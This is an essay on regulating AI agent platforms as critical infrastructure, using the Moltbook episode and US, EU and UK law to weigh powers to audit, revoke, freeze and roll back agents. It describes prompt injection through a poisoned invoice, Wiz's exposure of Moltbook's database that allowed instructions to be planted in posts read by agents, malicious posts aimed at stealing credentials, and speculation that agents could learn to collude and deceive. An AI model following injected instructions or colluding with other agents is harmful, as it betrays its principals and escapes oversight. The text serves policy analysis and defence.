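# Regulating AI agent platforms as critical infrastructure: audit logs, permission revocation, freezing and rollback

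## What agent platforms are and why some want them regulated like infrastructure

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through software tools, such as sending an email, changing a database or paying a bill, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. An agent platform is a service that runs agents for customers or lets agents interact with each other, and that controls some of their identity, permissions, memory or communication. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer such platforms to businesses. In early 2026 a forum for agents called Moltbook drew worldwide attention, and some commentators responded by proposing to regulate agent platforms like critical infrastructure, the legal category that covers power grids and payment systems. Operators would have to be able to show what their agents did, withdraw the agents' permissions, and stop or restore whole groups of them.

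### From an instruction to an outside effect

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from older software in two ways. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts on the world outside the conversation, for instance on a flight-booking site. It can also work from vague instructions, while a conventional program needs exact ones.

Suppose the office manager of a small firm types an instruction telling an AI agent to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier and email them a confirmation. The firm is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The platform's software combines the instruction with the agent's standing directions, some stored memory and a list of the tools it may use, and sends all of this as text to an AI model. This step is known as the model call. The model returns text in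 a fixed format that names a tool, in this case mailbox search, and the details to search for. The tool has not yet run, so nothing has happened outside the platform and the model.

To make the tool call, the platform checks that this agent may use the mailbox, attaches a credential, and sends the request to the firm's mail service. A credential is a secret or signed token that lets an agent use another system. The mail service issued this one when the manager connected the account. It checks the token and returns the invoice, without receiving the reasons for the request. The platform adds the invoice to the text and calls the model again. This time the output names the payment tool, an amount and an account number, and the bank checks the token it issued and makes the payment. In a third round, the platform sends the email.

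This loop is vulnerable because the model receives the invoice as text in the same stream as the manager's instruction. If a fraudster hides a sentence in the invoice, the model may follow it as an instruction too. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Stopping the agent after the bank has made the payment does not bring the money back.

Thousands of other firms may be using the same model at any moment. Chan and colleagues therefore use the term "agent instance" for the model as set up for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same agent can behave differently and may warrant different treatment, so an order to stop "the agent" must specify which instances it covers.

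Four parties take part in the invoice task, and each can interrupt it at a different point.

| Party | What it controls | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and the computers that run it | Model calls from a given platform or account |
| Agent platform | The agent's identity, memory and tool list, and often its credentials | Any agent or tool call that passes through it |
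| Connected service (the bank, the mail service) | The money, messages or files on which the agent acts | Requests that carry a given credential |
| Customer | The instruction and the original grant of access | Its own agents, and the access it granted |

One company may fill several of these roles. Meta, for example, runs an agent called Muse that connects to users' other apps. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes an investigation by several US states into reports that Muse exposed data such as bank balances. The reports are still allegations, but they concern an ordinary consumer version of the arrangement in the table, in which an agent has standing access to users' accounts.

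### Platforms that host agents and platforms where agents meet

The word "platform" covers two different services. One is a host, which runs the agent. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) lists Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform among the large commercial hosts, and examines a smaller one, Agentverse, in detail. Developers upload an agent's code to Agentverse, start and stop it by command, and fetch a log of what it did. Agentverse also keeps a public registry, with over 36,000 agents in early 2026, and a mailbox that holds messages for agents that are offline. Agentverse stores secrets by customer account rather than by agent, which Dey and Viradecha consider a security problem when one customer runs many agents.

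A meeting place does much less than a host. Moltbook gives an agent an account, a token for posting and a feed to read. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that, as DW notes, can run locally on a user's own device. The agent's memory and the keys to its owner's mailbox can therefore sit on the owner's computer, where Moltbook has no control over them. Agentverse, with its registry and mailbox, is both a host and a meeting place. The distinction still determines what an operator can do in an emergency. A host can halt an agent in the middle of a task, while a forum operator can close the agent's account and delete its posts but can't stop the agent from running.

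### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where agents would post and humans would only watch. He said he had written none of its code and had left that to an AI assistant. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), over 150,000 agents registered within seventy-two hours, and posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean religion and the obsolescence of humanity spread widely on other networks.

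The size of this population depends heavily on what one counts. Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million agents, and De Mooy (2026), in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, puts sign-ups at more than 2.8 million by late February. But the cloud-security company Wiz, which got into the site's database, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of some 88 agents each. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so anyone could register millions of agents with a short script. Far fewer were active. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents in a data set of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. On a site like this, a regulatory threshold based on registered agents would mostly reflect scripted sign-ups.

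While browsing Moltbook as ordinary visitors, Wiz's researchers found a key to its database in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about which rows each user may see, but Moltbook had not switched those rules on. The key gave access to 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, along with about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained working keys to other companies' services, including OpenAI's. The researchers could also rewrite existing posts, even after the first fix. Since thousands of agents read the posts as input, anyone with write access could feed instructions to all of them. The operator fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz reported the first.

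Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours, according to Li. When it returned in early February, it had cancelled every agent's token, so each owner had to reconnect by hand. The operator had stopped every account and withdrawn every permission at once, a crude version of two of the powers that the proposal asks for. But the reset only withdrew the right to post on Moltbook. An agent that had already picked up a malicious instruction there kept whatever access its owner had given it elsewhere. The reset also shut out accounts that had done nothing wrong. Of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous, 75.4% did not appear again during the study period, though some of their owners may not have noticed the outage.

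It is harder to tell how far the agents acted on their own. Li looked for evidence in the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an undisturbed agent should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who orders a post breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li takes as a sign of human influence. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* likewise reports that humans exploited the site's weak security to publish a famous post in which an agent seemed to rally others to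 invent a secret language.

Uneven timing is weaker evidence of human steering than it may seem, though. *Form Without Function* (2026) classes 99 accounts as irregular out of the 100 most active that were still posting or commenting near the end of its data. Yet their typical gaps were under four minutes, and one account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to type. Li's timing classes also did not match promotional language or the owners' profiles, so the main evidence for them is that accounts with irregular timing came back first after the outage. That would be expected if people were steering them, but the reset required every owner to reconnect by hand, so accounts with attentive owners would have come back first in any case.

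In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) takes a middle position that fits this evidence better than either extreme. Owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and the agent then posts and replies without further instructions. Moltbook could not reliably tell even this kind of agent from a human running a script. It later added a puzzle meant to keep humans out, but a human can pass it by giving it to a language model. For an operator that must show who did what, being unable to tell agents from humans is a more basic failure than any of the strange posts.

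10a Labs also measured what agents were reading. Its automated classifier marked 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful, but this figure needs caution because most of those posts were marked as "manipulative" rhetoric, the category on which human reviewers most often disagreed with the classifier. A narrower class of 3,378 posts, or about 1.5%, was outright malicious, such as attempts to steal credentials or to get agents to run commands on their owners' machines. A security specialist reviewed posts in this class by hand. Even that share is large for software that reads continuously and tends to follow instructions. The risk extends beyond the site because, as Tran (2026) explains in *Lessons from Moltbook*, whoever hijacks an agent may inherit its existing access to inboxes, calendars, files and connected services.

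Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, Fortune, 2026), and it moved Moltbook's team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. The site is still running. By its own count, it had about 2.9 million registered agents in June, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner.

### The proposal

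The call for regulation comes from *AI social platforms like Moltbook are potential accelerators of existential risk*, an undated page from the Lifeboat Foundation, which focuses on threats to human survival. The page has no byline, and its author has not been traced. It asks governments to regulate these platforms "more like critical infrastructure" and to prioritize auditability and reversibility, including the powers to revoke permissions and to "freeze or roll back agent populations".

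Auditability depends on an audit log, a record of what each agent did, under whose authority and with what result, kept so that others can check it. Revocation withdraws a permission so that the agent can no longer use it. A freeze stops agents from acting but keeps their state for inspection or restart. Rollback returns agents to an earlier state and undoes the effects of their actions as far as possible. These are two separate tasks, but the Lifeboat text does not distinguish them. An agent population is either all the agents on a platform or a subset with something in common, such as a model version, a customer or a tool.

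The proposal rests on the argument that agents on a shared social network could become more capable together than any of them is alone, by tutoring one another, passing tools around and refining what works. Through the same exchanges, they could learn to collude, to deceive, and to spread ideas that are good at persuading other agents but that humans would not recognise. The Lifeboat list includes influence campaigns, economic manipulation and cyberattacks as nearer dangers, and humans losing control of AI altogether as a distant one.

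Moltbook supports the first half of this much better than the second. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post and that agents almost never returned one another's attention, which makes Moltbook a poor setting for agents to teach one another. De Mooy, who also wants new rules, accepts that Moltbook did not show agents developing coordination of their own, and attributes this to their lacking lasting memory and shared history, both of which newer agents are acquiring. The exposed tokens, malicious posts and inherited permissions, however, are documented and can be explained without a theory of machine culture. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, made roughly this case to Fortune (2026). He called the spectacle of talking agents mostly performance and partly fake, and asked what would happen once similar systems manage company infrastructure or financial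 transactions.

Chalhoub's question and the powers listed in the proposal are more relevant to hosts than to forums. Only a service that runs agents or holds their credentials can fully freeze them. The proposal therefore fits a business platform better than it fits the site that inspired it.

Advisorpedia's *Agent Identity Is the Next Internet Battleground* also urges that networks between agents be treated as critical infrastructure from the start. De Mooy shares the diagnosis, arguing that current rules examine one model at a time and miss harm that arises between systems, but she proposes different remedies. She asks for disclosure of which models were trained on which others' outputs, shared monitoring across companies, and active study of Moltbook itself as a research site. She does not propose emergency powers over agents. Chan and colleagues do include rollbacks and "oversight layers",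 which let a person intervene in an agent's actions, in what they call agent infrastructure. They use the term for systems and protocols outside the agent that shape its dealings with the world, as traffic lights do for drivers. This is an engineering concept with no legal status. Requiring these tools and classifying a company as critical infrastructure are separate decisions, and either could be made without the other.

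### A hypothetical platform

Whether such powers would work depends a good deal on scale and speed. A hypothetical host might have 200,000 agents and 10,000 business customers, with each agent taking one outside action per minute, such as a payment, a message or a change to a record. These figures are invented. The number of agents is close to the number of active accounts that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted on Moltbook, but in this example the agents hold business credentials and work around the clock.

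The average customer has 20 agents. Together the agents take 200,000 actions a minute, 12 million an hour and 288 million a day. They would take 23 million actions, the number of posts and comments in the Moltbook data set, in just under two hours. If one action in 10,000 went wrong, the platform would produce 20 errors a minute, or 28,800 a day. If an order to stop everything took ten minutes to carry out, the agents would complete another 2 million actions.

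## What critical-infrastructure status does in law

If a government declared the hypothetical host and its 200,000 agents to be critical infrastructure, the host's new duties would depend on the country and the statute. It might have to stop its agents in less than ten minutes, or it might acquire no new duties. In the United States the label mostly gives companies access to federal help. The European Union imposes security duties on whole classes of digital companies and lets financial regulators single out the technology suppliers that banks depend on. The United Kingdom is close to passing a law that would do some of each. Large agent hosts already fall under several of these regimes, but the rules mainly protect a service against attack and failure and hardly regulate what its agents do.

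### The United States: sixteen sectors and few duties

The main US definition comes from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The wording is still in the US Code, and later statutes often borrow it. A software service can qualify, since the assets may be virtual, but the test is how much damage losing the service would do. An agent host might pass it if hospitals could not schedule operations without its agents. The Lifeboat proposal focuses more on harm that agents do while the platform is working normally, which this test does not measure.

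The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) shows that later policy documents use broader language than the statute. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates this work for the federal government, keeps a list of 55 national critical functions and counts their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" as a danger. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 also required CISA to identify companies whose infrastructure could cause cascading national harm if it malfunctioned. An agent population that sends thousands of wrong payments fits this language better than the statute's.

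Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater. Each has a lead agency, officially its "sector risk management agency", which assesses the sector's risks, passes on warnings and helps companies during an incident. CISA leads eight sectors, including information technology. The Treasury leads financial services, and the Department of Energy leads energy. Being a lead agency does not give an agency general power to write binding rules, though some have that power under other laws.

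Companies in a designated sector receive security software, help with incident response and continuity planning, access to a federal system that monitors networks for weaknesses, and threat intelligence prepared for the sector, often free of charge (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Designation also affects whom agencies help first when resources are short. When the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems in January 2017, for example, state and local officials gained priority for federal security help, kept control of their elections, and did not have to meet any new federal technical standard.

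The help has become less certain. In March 2025 the department ended the arrangements under which companies and agencies had held confidential talks since 2006, and an executive order that month shifted more responsibility for preparedness to the states. The Congressional Research Service reports that a replacement framework was under consideration in early 2026. A sector that joined now might therefore get less help than one that joined in 2023.

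Belonging to a critical sector is also different from being on a list of critical assets, and such lists have a poor record. The department's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and came to include petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light-rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately. Stricter criteria had cut a later priority list to 1,404 assets by May 2021, but CISA and others told congressional auditors that its results were of little use. Agent platforms would raise the same question of what counts as one asset. An official could list the company, one of its services, or only the agents that work for hospitals, and the choice would affect what a freeze order covers.

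A commercial host almost certainly belongs to the information technology sector already, which CISA defines broadly enough to include software and IT services. Matt Hayden, a former senior Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expects at least the most advanced AI models to be covered one day, either in a new sector or in existing ones. Moving agent platforms from the IT sector into a new AI sector might change their lead agency and their priority for help, but it would not require them to build a freeze function.

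The critical-infrastructure label can acquire legal force when another law refers to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CISA published advisory guidelines on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure, and some states made them law by writing them into their exemptions from workplace closures. Federal sentencing guidelines allow longer sentences for hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure, which protects operators but imposes no duties on them. Congress came closest to a general duty in 2022, when it ordered CISA to create a mandatory incident-reporting scheme across all sectors. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security was still arranging meetings to hear comments on it in February 2026.

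### Where binding duties come from: the electricity grid

Electricity companies do have to meet technical rules, which come from the Federal Power Act. Section 215, which Congress added in 2005, applies to the users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, roughly the high-voltage network and the generators that feed it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, drafts standards, and companies must comply once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Fines for violations can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day.

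Several of these standards resemble the powers over agents that the Lifeboat proposal calls for. When a company dismisses someone who had remote access to its more important control systems, it has 24 hours to remove that access. It must log successful and failed logins to such systems, along with any malicious code it detects, and keep the logs for at least 90 days for the most important ones. It must also write and test plans for restoring the systems after a failure. Utilities already practise forms of audit, revocation and recovery, but for human staff and industrial equipment. The 24-hour limit would be far too long for the hypothetical host, whose agents take 288 million actions in that time.

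The Secretary of Energy can also order operators to take specified measures during a declared grid emergency caused by a cyber intrusion, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute granting this power has its own definition of critical electric infrastructure, which includes systems whose loss would "negatively affect" security, the economy or public health. That is a much lower threshold than the "debilitating" effect in the 2001 act, and the secretary has full discretion in applying it during the emergency.

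To regulate agent platforms the same way, Congress would have to say which companies the law covers, who writes the standards and what the penalties are. An executive decision to add a seventeenth sector would settle none of that. Standard-setters would also have less shared practice to draw on. Grid engineers had decades of it before their rules became mandatory, whereas hosts still differ on matters as basic as whether to store secrets by agent or by customer.

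### NIS2 and the European cloud

The EU's main cybersecurity law for important services is Directive 2022/2555, known as NIS2. Because it is a directive, it binds companies through national laws, which EU countries had to adopt by 17 October 2024. Several missed the deadline, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

NIS2 usually applies to a company without an authority having to designate it. A company is covered if it provides a listed type of service in the EU and is at least medium-sized, which generally means 50 or more employees, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Some providers, such as those that run the internet's naming system, are covered whatever their size. Cloud-computing, data-centre and managed-service providers are all listed in the annex of highly critical sectors. A large provider of these services, usually one with at least 250 employees,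 is an "essential entity", which authorities can inspect at any time. A medium-sized one is normally an "important entity", and authorities generally act only when they have evidence that it has broken the rules.

The cloud category matters most for a host. NIS2 defines a cloud-computing service as a digital service that gives customers on-demand, remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. Under its explanatory recitals, this can include software that customers use online. A host that runs thousands of customers' agents on shared servers fits this description closely. The data-centre category covers the buildings, power and equipment behind these services, so a host that rents its servers is a customer of a data-centre provider. The managed-service category covers companies that install, run or maintain other organisations' IT systems, on site or remotely. A platform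 whose agents administer customers' databases could also fall into this category, but one whose agents only answer customers' emails probably would not.

It is less clear whether NIS2 covers forums like Moltbook. The directive lists social networks in its second annex, for other critical sectors, and defines them as platforms on which end-users connect, share and communicate with each other. On Moltbook, software agents do this. A regulator could argue that the agents' owners are the end-users and communicate through them, but the drafters plainly had people in mind. Moltbook is more likely to meet the size test since Meta bought it, because the EU generally counts a parent company's staff and turnover. NIS2 mostly does not cover self-hosted agents, since an owner who runs OpenClaw on a laptop is not providing a listed service to anyone.

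A company covered by NIS2 must manage the risks to its network and information systems. The required measures include incident handling, backups, disaster recovery, supply-chain security and access control, and senior management must approve them. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets more precise requirements for cloud, data-centre, managed-service and social-network providers, among others. These providers must keep logs that record, where appropriate, privileged access and changes to users' permissions. They must also withdraw access rights when someone leaves or changes jobs, and test their backups.

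On paper, then, a large European agent host already has to log, revoke and restore. But NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A hacker stealing the tokens of 10,000 agents is clearly an incident. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays ten times the right amount, every system has worked as built, and the host could reasonably say that nothing was compromised. A prompt injection falls between the two, because the attacker has corrupted the agent's behaviour without breaking into any server. NIS2 therefore covers Moltbook's exposed database much more clearly than it covers agents that collude or make mistakes.

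Keeping a service running can also conflict with being able to stop it. NIS2 treats an outage as harm, and a host that froze all its agents would cause an outage for every customer. The law does not forbid this, since containing an attack often means taking systems offline. But a host built for continuity, with spare servers that take over when others fail, may find it harder to stop everything.

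National authorities can fine essential and important entities. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case. If an essential entity ignores their orders, the authorities can ask for its chief executive to be temporarily banned from managerial duties. For cloud and managed-service providers, authorities in the country of the company's main EU establishment take the lead. A foreign provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative there.

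The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which is separate from NIS2, required governments to identify "critical entities" by 17 July 2026. Cloud providers can receive this label, but the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of the resulting duties because NIS2 already applies. If a government named an agent host as a critical entity, the host would become an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size, which would be the main effect for a small host.

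### DORA and the suppliers of banks

The EU's financial-sector law singles out individual technology companies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 and directly binds banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Each company must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For suppliers that support a critical or important function, such as payments, it must also secure rights to inspect and audit them and have a plan for leaving. These duties apply regardless of the supplier's size or prominence. A bank that uses an agent platform to process payments should already be able to audit it, because DORA requires the bank to put that right in the contract.

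A further regime applies to critical suppliers. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to identify which suppliers the financial system depends on. They consider how far a large failure at the supplier would spread, how important its financial customers are, how heavily those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The first list, from November 2025, named nineteen companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The owners of three large commercial agent hosts therefore already have this status, but because of their cloud services in general.

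Once the authorities have designated a supplier, one of them becomes its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and issue recommendations on matters such as security and subcontracting. Its oversight covers agent services to the extent that financial companies use them for important work. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

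The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't, and the overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service, wholly or in part, until the supplier has dealt with the risk, and if necessary to end their contracts. This is the closest thing in current EU infrastructure law to an order to freeze agents, but it would not stop other customers' agents or reverse payments that agents had already made.

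### The United Kingdom's critical-supplier power

Britain still relies mainly on its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which implemented the EU directive that preceded NIS2. They cover operators of essential services such as energy and drinking water, as well as cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines. A medium-sized or large agent host probably counts as a cloud provider under these rules too, regulated by the Information Commissioner. The regulations do not cover social networks, so an agent forum falls outside them.

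The government introduced a bill on 12 November 2025 that would extend this regime to data centres, companies that remotely control large electrical loads, and managed-service providers (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the changes largely in line with NIS2. The bill is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on 7 December. Many of the bill's main reforms will need secondary legislation even after it passes (Travers Smith, *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

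The managed-service category could cover some agent platforms, depending on the final wording. One amendment, published by UK Parliament, would exclude software support unless the supplier has "ongoing privileged administrative access" to the customer's systems, meaning that it can change their configuration, install software or exercise administrative control. That wording would cover a platform whose agents maintain a hospital's servers, but it might not cover one whose agents read the hospital's mail and pay its invoices, even though they could do serious damage with those permissions. A definition based on control of computers fits agents poorly, because their most dangerous permissions may involve money or messages.

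The power to designate critical suppliers is more flexible, because it depends on a company's importance to its customers. As introduced, the bill would let a regulator designate a company that relies on network and information systems to supply a regulated organisation directly. The regulator would have to judge that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service, and that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in at least part of the UK. Secondary legislation would set out detailed security duties.

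Suppose the hypothetical host, too small to be regulated as a cloud provider, ran the agents that schedule repairs for a large water company. The water regulator could designate the host as a critical supplier even if all its other customers were small shops. It could not designate the host's model provider on the same ground, because the model provider supplies the host and not the water company. If the host were a regulated cloud provider, its own regulator could designate the model provider as a critical supplier to the host, provided the expected disruption was serious enough. Regulators can therefore designate suppliers at more than one level of a supply chain, but only if each one directly supplies a regulated customer.

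The government also wants the bill to deal with AI more directly. On 12 October, the minister for AI announced that ministers were considering how the regime could protect essential services against AI cyberattacks and loss of control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The statement mentioned near-miss reporting and ways to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations. A week later, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent their recurrence, and consultation and secondary legislation would follow.

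Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause far more broadly, arguing that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The 2018 regulations and NIS2 already apply to foreign cloud providers that serve local customers, so foreign reach alone would not be unusual. The larger change would be to regulate a company because it makes AI, whether or not it provides a listed service or supplies an essential one. If Smith's reading is right, a model provider could come under the regime without the chain of customers that the critical-supplier power requires.

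### AI inside infrastructure and AI as infrastructure

A water company that uses AI to monitor the pressure in its pipes is using AI inside critical infrastructure. An agent host that thousands of companies depend on may itself be critical infrastructure, even if none of its agents operates physical equipment. The law attaches different duties to these two cases, though public debate often treats them as the same.

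Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a "safety component" in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital describes these components more narrowly, as ones that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud-computing centres. An agent that runs the pumps at a waterworks would count under the definition if its failure could endanger people, but perhaps not under the recital, because the waterworks could not function without it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, so the operator of such an agent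 would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

Makers of high-risk systems must document the systems, manage their risks, build in automatic logging and design them so that a person can stop them safely. Under the original act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III category. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027.

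An AI system that controls the fire alarms in the hypothetical host's server halls could be high-risk, while the 200,000 agents on those servers, which pay invoices and change records for ordinary businesses, would fall outside this category. The classification depends on what each system is used for, regardless of how many systems the host runs.

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) also start from AI used inside infrastructure. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They contrast a model failure at a bank, which might trigger a needless fraud alert, with one at a utility, which might cut off power. This contrast works for a model that only flags suspicious payments, but less well for agents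 that make payments, because a shared fault in those agents could move real money at many companies at once.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI itself depends on infrastructure, including data centres, power, water and telecommunications. They expect AI to replace human staff gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. This affects the case for emergency powers, because if a utility has handed its repair scheduling to agents and dismissed its human schedulers, an order to freeze the host would also stop the repairs. As agents become more essential to infrastructure, a regulator has to know more about what depends on a platform before shutting it down.

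The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. The British row combines the rules in force with those in the bill, and the power grid represents the regulated sectors in the United States.

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Supervisor | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sector system (in force) | Activity in one of 16 sectors | None from sector status alone; mostly voluntary cooperation and federal help | CISA as coordinator, with a lead agency for each sector | None from sector status alone |
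| US grid standards (in force) | Using, owning or operating the bulk-power system | Access control, logging, recovery plans; emergency orders | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, with the industry's standards body; Secretary of Energy for emergency orders | Can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day |
| NIS2 (in force through national laws) | A listed service and, usually, at least medium size | Security risk management, backups, access control, incident reports | National authorities | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities; €7 million or 1.4% for important ones |
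| DORA's critical suppliers (in force) | Designation by the European supervisory authorities | Give information, accept inspections, answer recommendations | One of the three authorities as lead overseer | Daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for obstruction; banks may have to stop using the service |
| UK 2018 regulations (in force) and 2025 bill (not yet law) | An essential or listed digital service; under the bill also data centres, managed services and designated critical suppliers | Security measures and incident reports; details for critical suppliers to follow | Sector regulators and the Information Commissioner | Now up to £17 million; under the bill as introduced, up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
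| EU AI Act, critical-infrastructure category (duties postponed to December 2027) | An AI system intended as a safety component in listed infrastructure | Risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight | National market-surveillance authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

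## Which agent platforms would qualify, and whether they should

Large agent hosts already fall under several infrastructure laws, mostly because they are cloud services. In the United States, some advocates want the president to go further and make AI its own critical-infrastructure sector. *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), written by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents their case most fully. It covers the whole AI industry, including chip factories, so only part of its argument applies to agent platforms.

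### The case for an AI sector

Kelly and Maksimov divide the sector into model developers, the data centres that run the models, makers of specialised chips, and platforms that "deploy and serve AI models at scale". Agent hosts belong in the last group, though the report does not discuss them separately. A forum like Moltbook probably falls outside it because it serves no models.

The report then applies a four-part test that CISA proposed after Congress asked it to review the list of sectors. A sector must consist of assets with a common function, and its disruption must cause debilitating harm. Its risks must also be poorly managed under existing rules, and it must benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

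The argument about harm starts with concentration, because a handful of companies make the foundation models on which other AI products run, and they train them on overlapping data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls the result an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on one model and so tend to fail together. An attacker who corrupts that model may affect every product built on it. The report's closest example to an agent platform is Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into its official release, and only a syntax error kept them from running and doing damage.

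Kelly and Maksimov add that AI and older infrastructure depend on each other, so a failure in one can spread to the other. Data centres cluster in a few regions. If their protective equipment disconnects many of them at once during a grid disturbance, the sudden drop in demand can destabilise the regional grid, and a resulting blackout can take down more AI services. The large transformers that feed data centres can take months or years to replace, but most centres have only short-term backup power. The threat is already real, since Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

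However, much of this evidence concerns AI companies' property. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would cost the developer a lot of money without interrupting any hospital's work. The adoption figures mostly measure use rather than dependence. In a 2024 survey that the report cites, 64% of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week, but the survey does not show how many services would stop without them. The points about shared models and compromised releases apply best to agent hosts, because either problem could cause thousands of agents to act wrongly at once.

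The report also has to explain why AI should get its own sector when space systems and the bioeconomy did not. CISA had proposed evaluating both, but the presidential memorandum of April 2024 left them out. Officials explained that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough, and that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one made no sense. Kelly and Maksimov reply that AI has distinctive weaknesses, such as poisoned training data, and that space already had regulators while AI has none equal to its risks. This answers the objection about the bioeconomy but is less convincing on space, because the report's own central claim is that AI has also spread through nearly all other sectors.

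If the president accepted the case, a memorandum would name a lead agency for AI, identify "systemically important entities" that get help first, and bring the sector under the 2022 incident-reporting law. Kelly and Maksimov also want Congress to provide for enforceable security standards. They do not ask for powers to freeze agents or roll them back, so adopting all their recommendations would not by itself give a government a way to stop an agent population.

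### The administration's response

President Trump had not created an AI sector by the end of November 2026. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, had rejected the idea before the report appeared. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he sees AI as "generated and derived from" infrastructure, and thinks only its inputs, such as data centres and communications networks, are probably critical. He also said CISA was moving away from broad sectors towards "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

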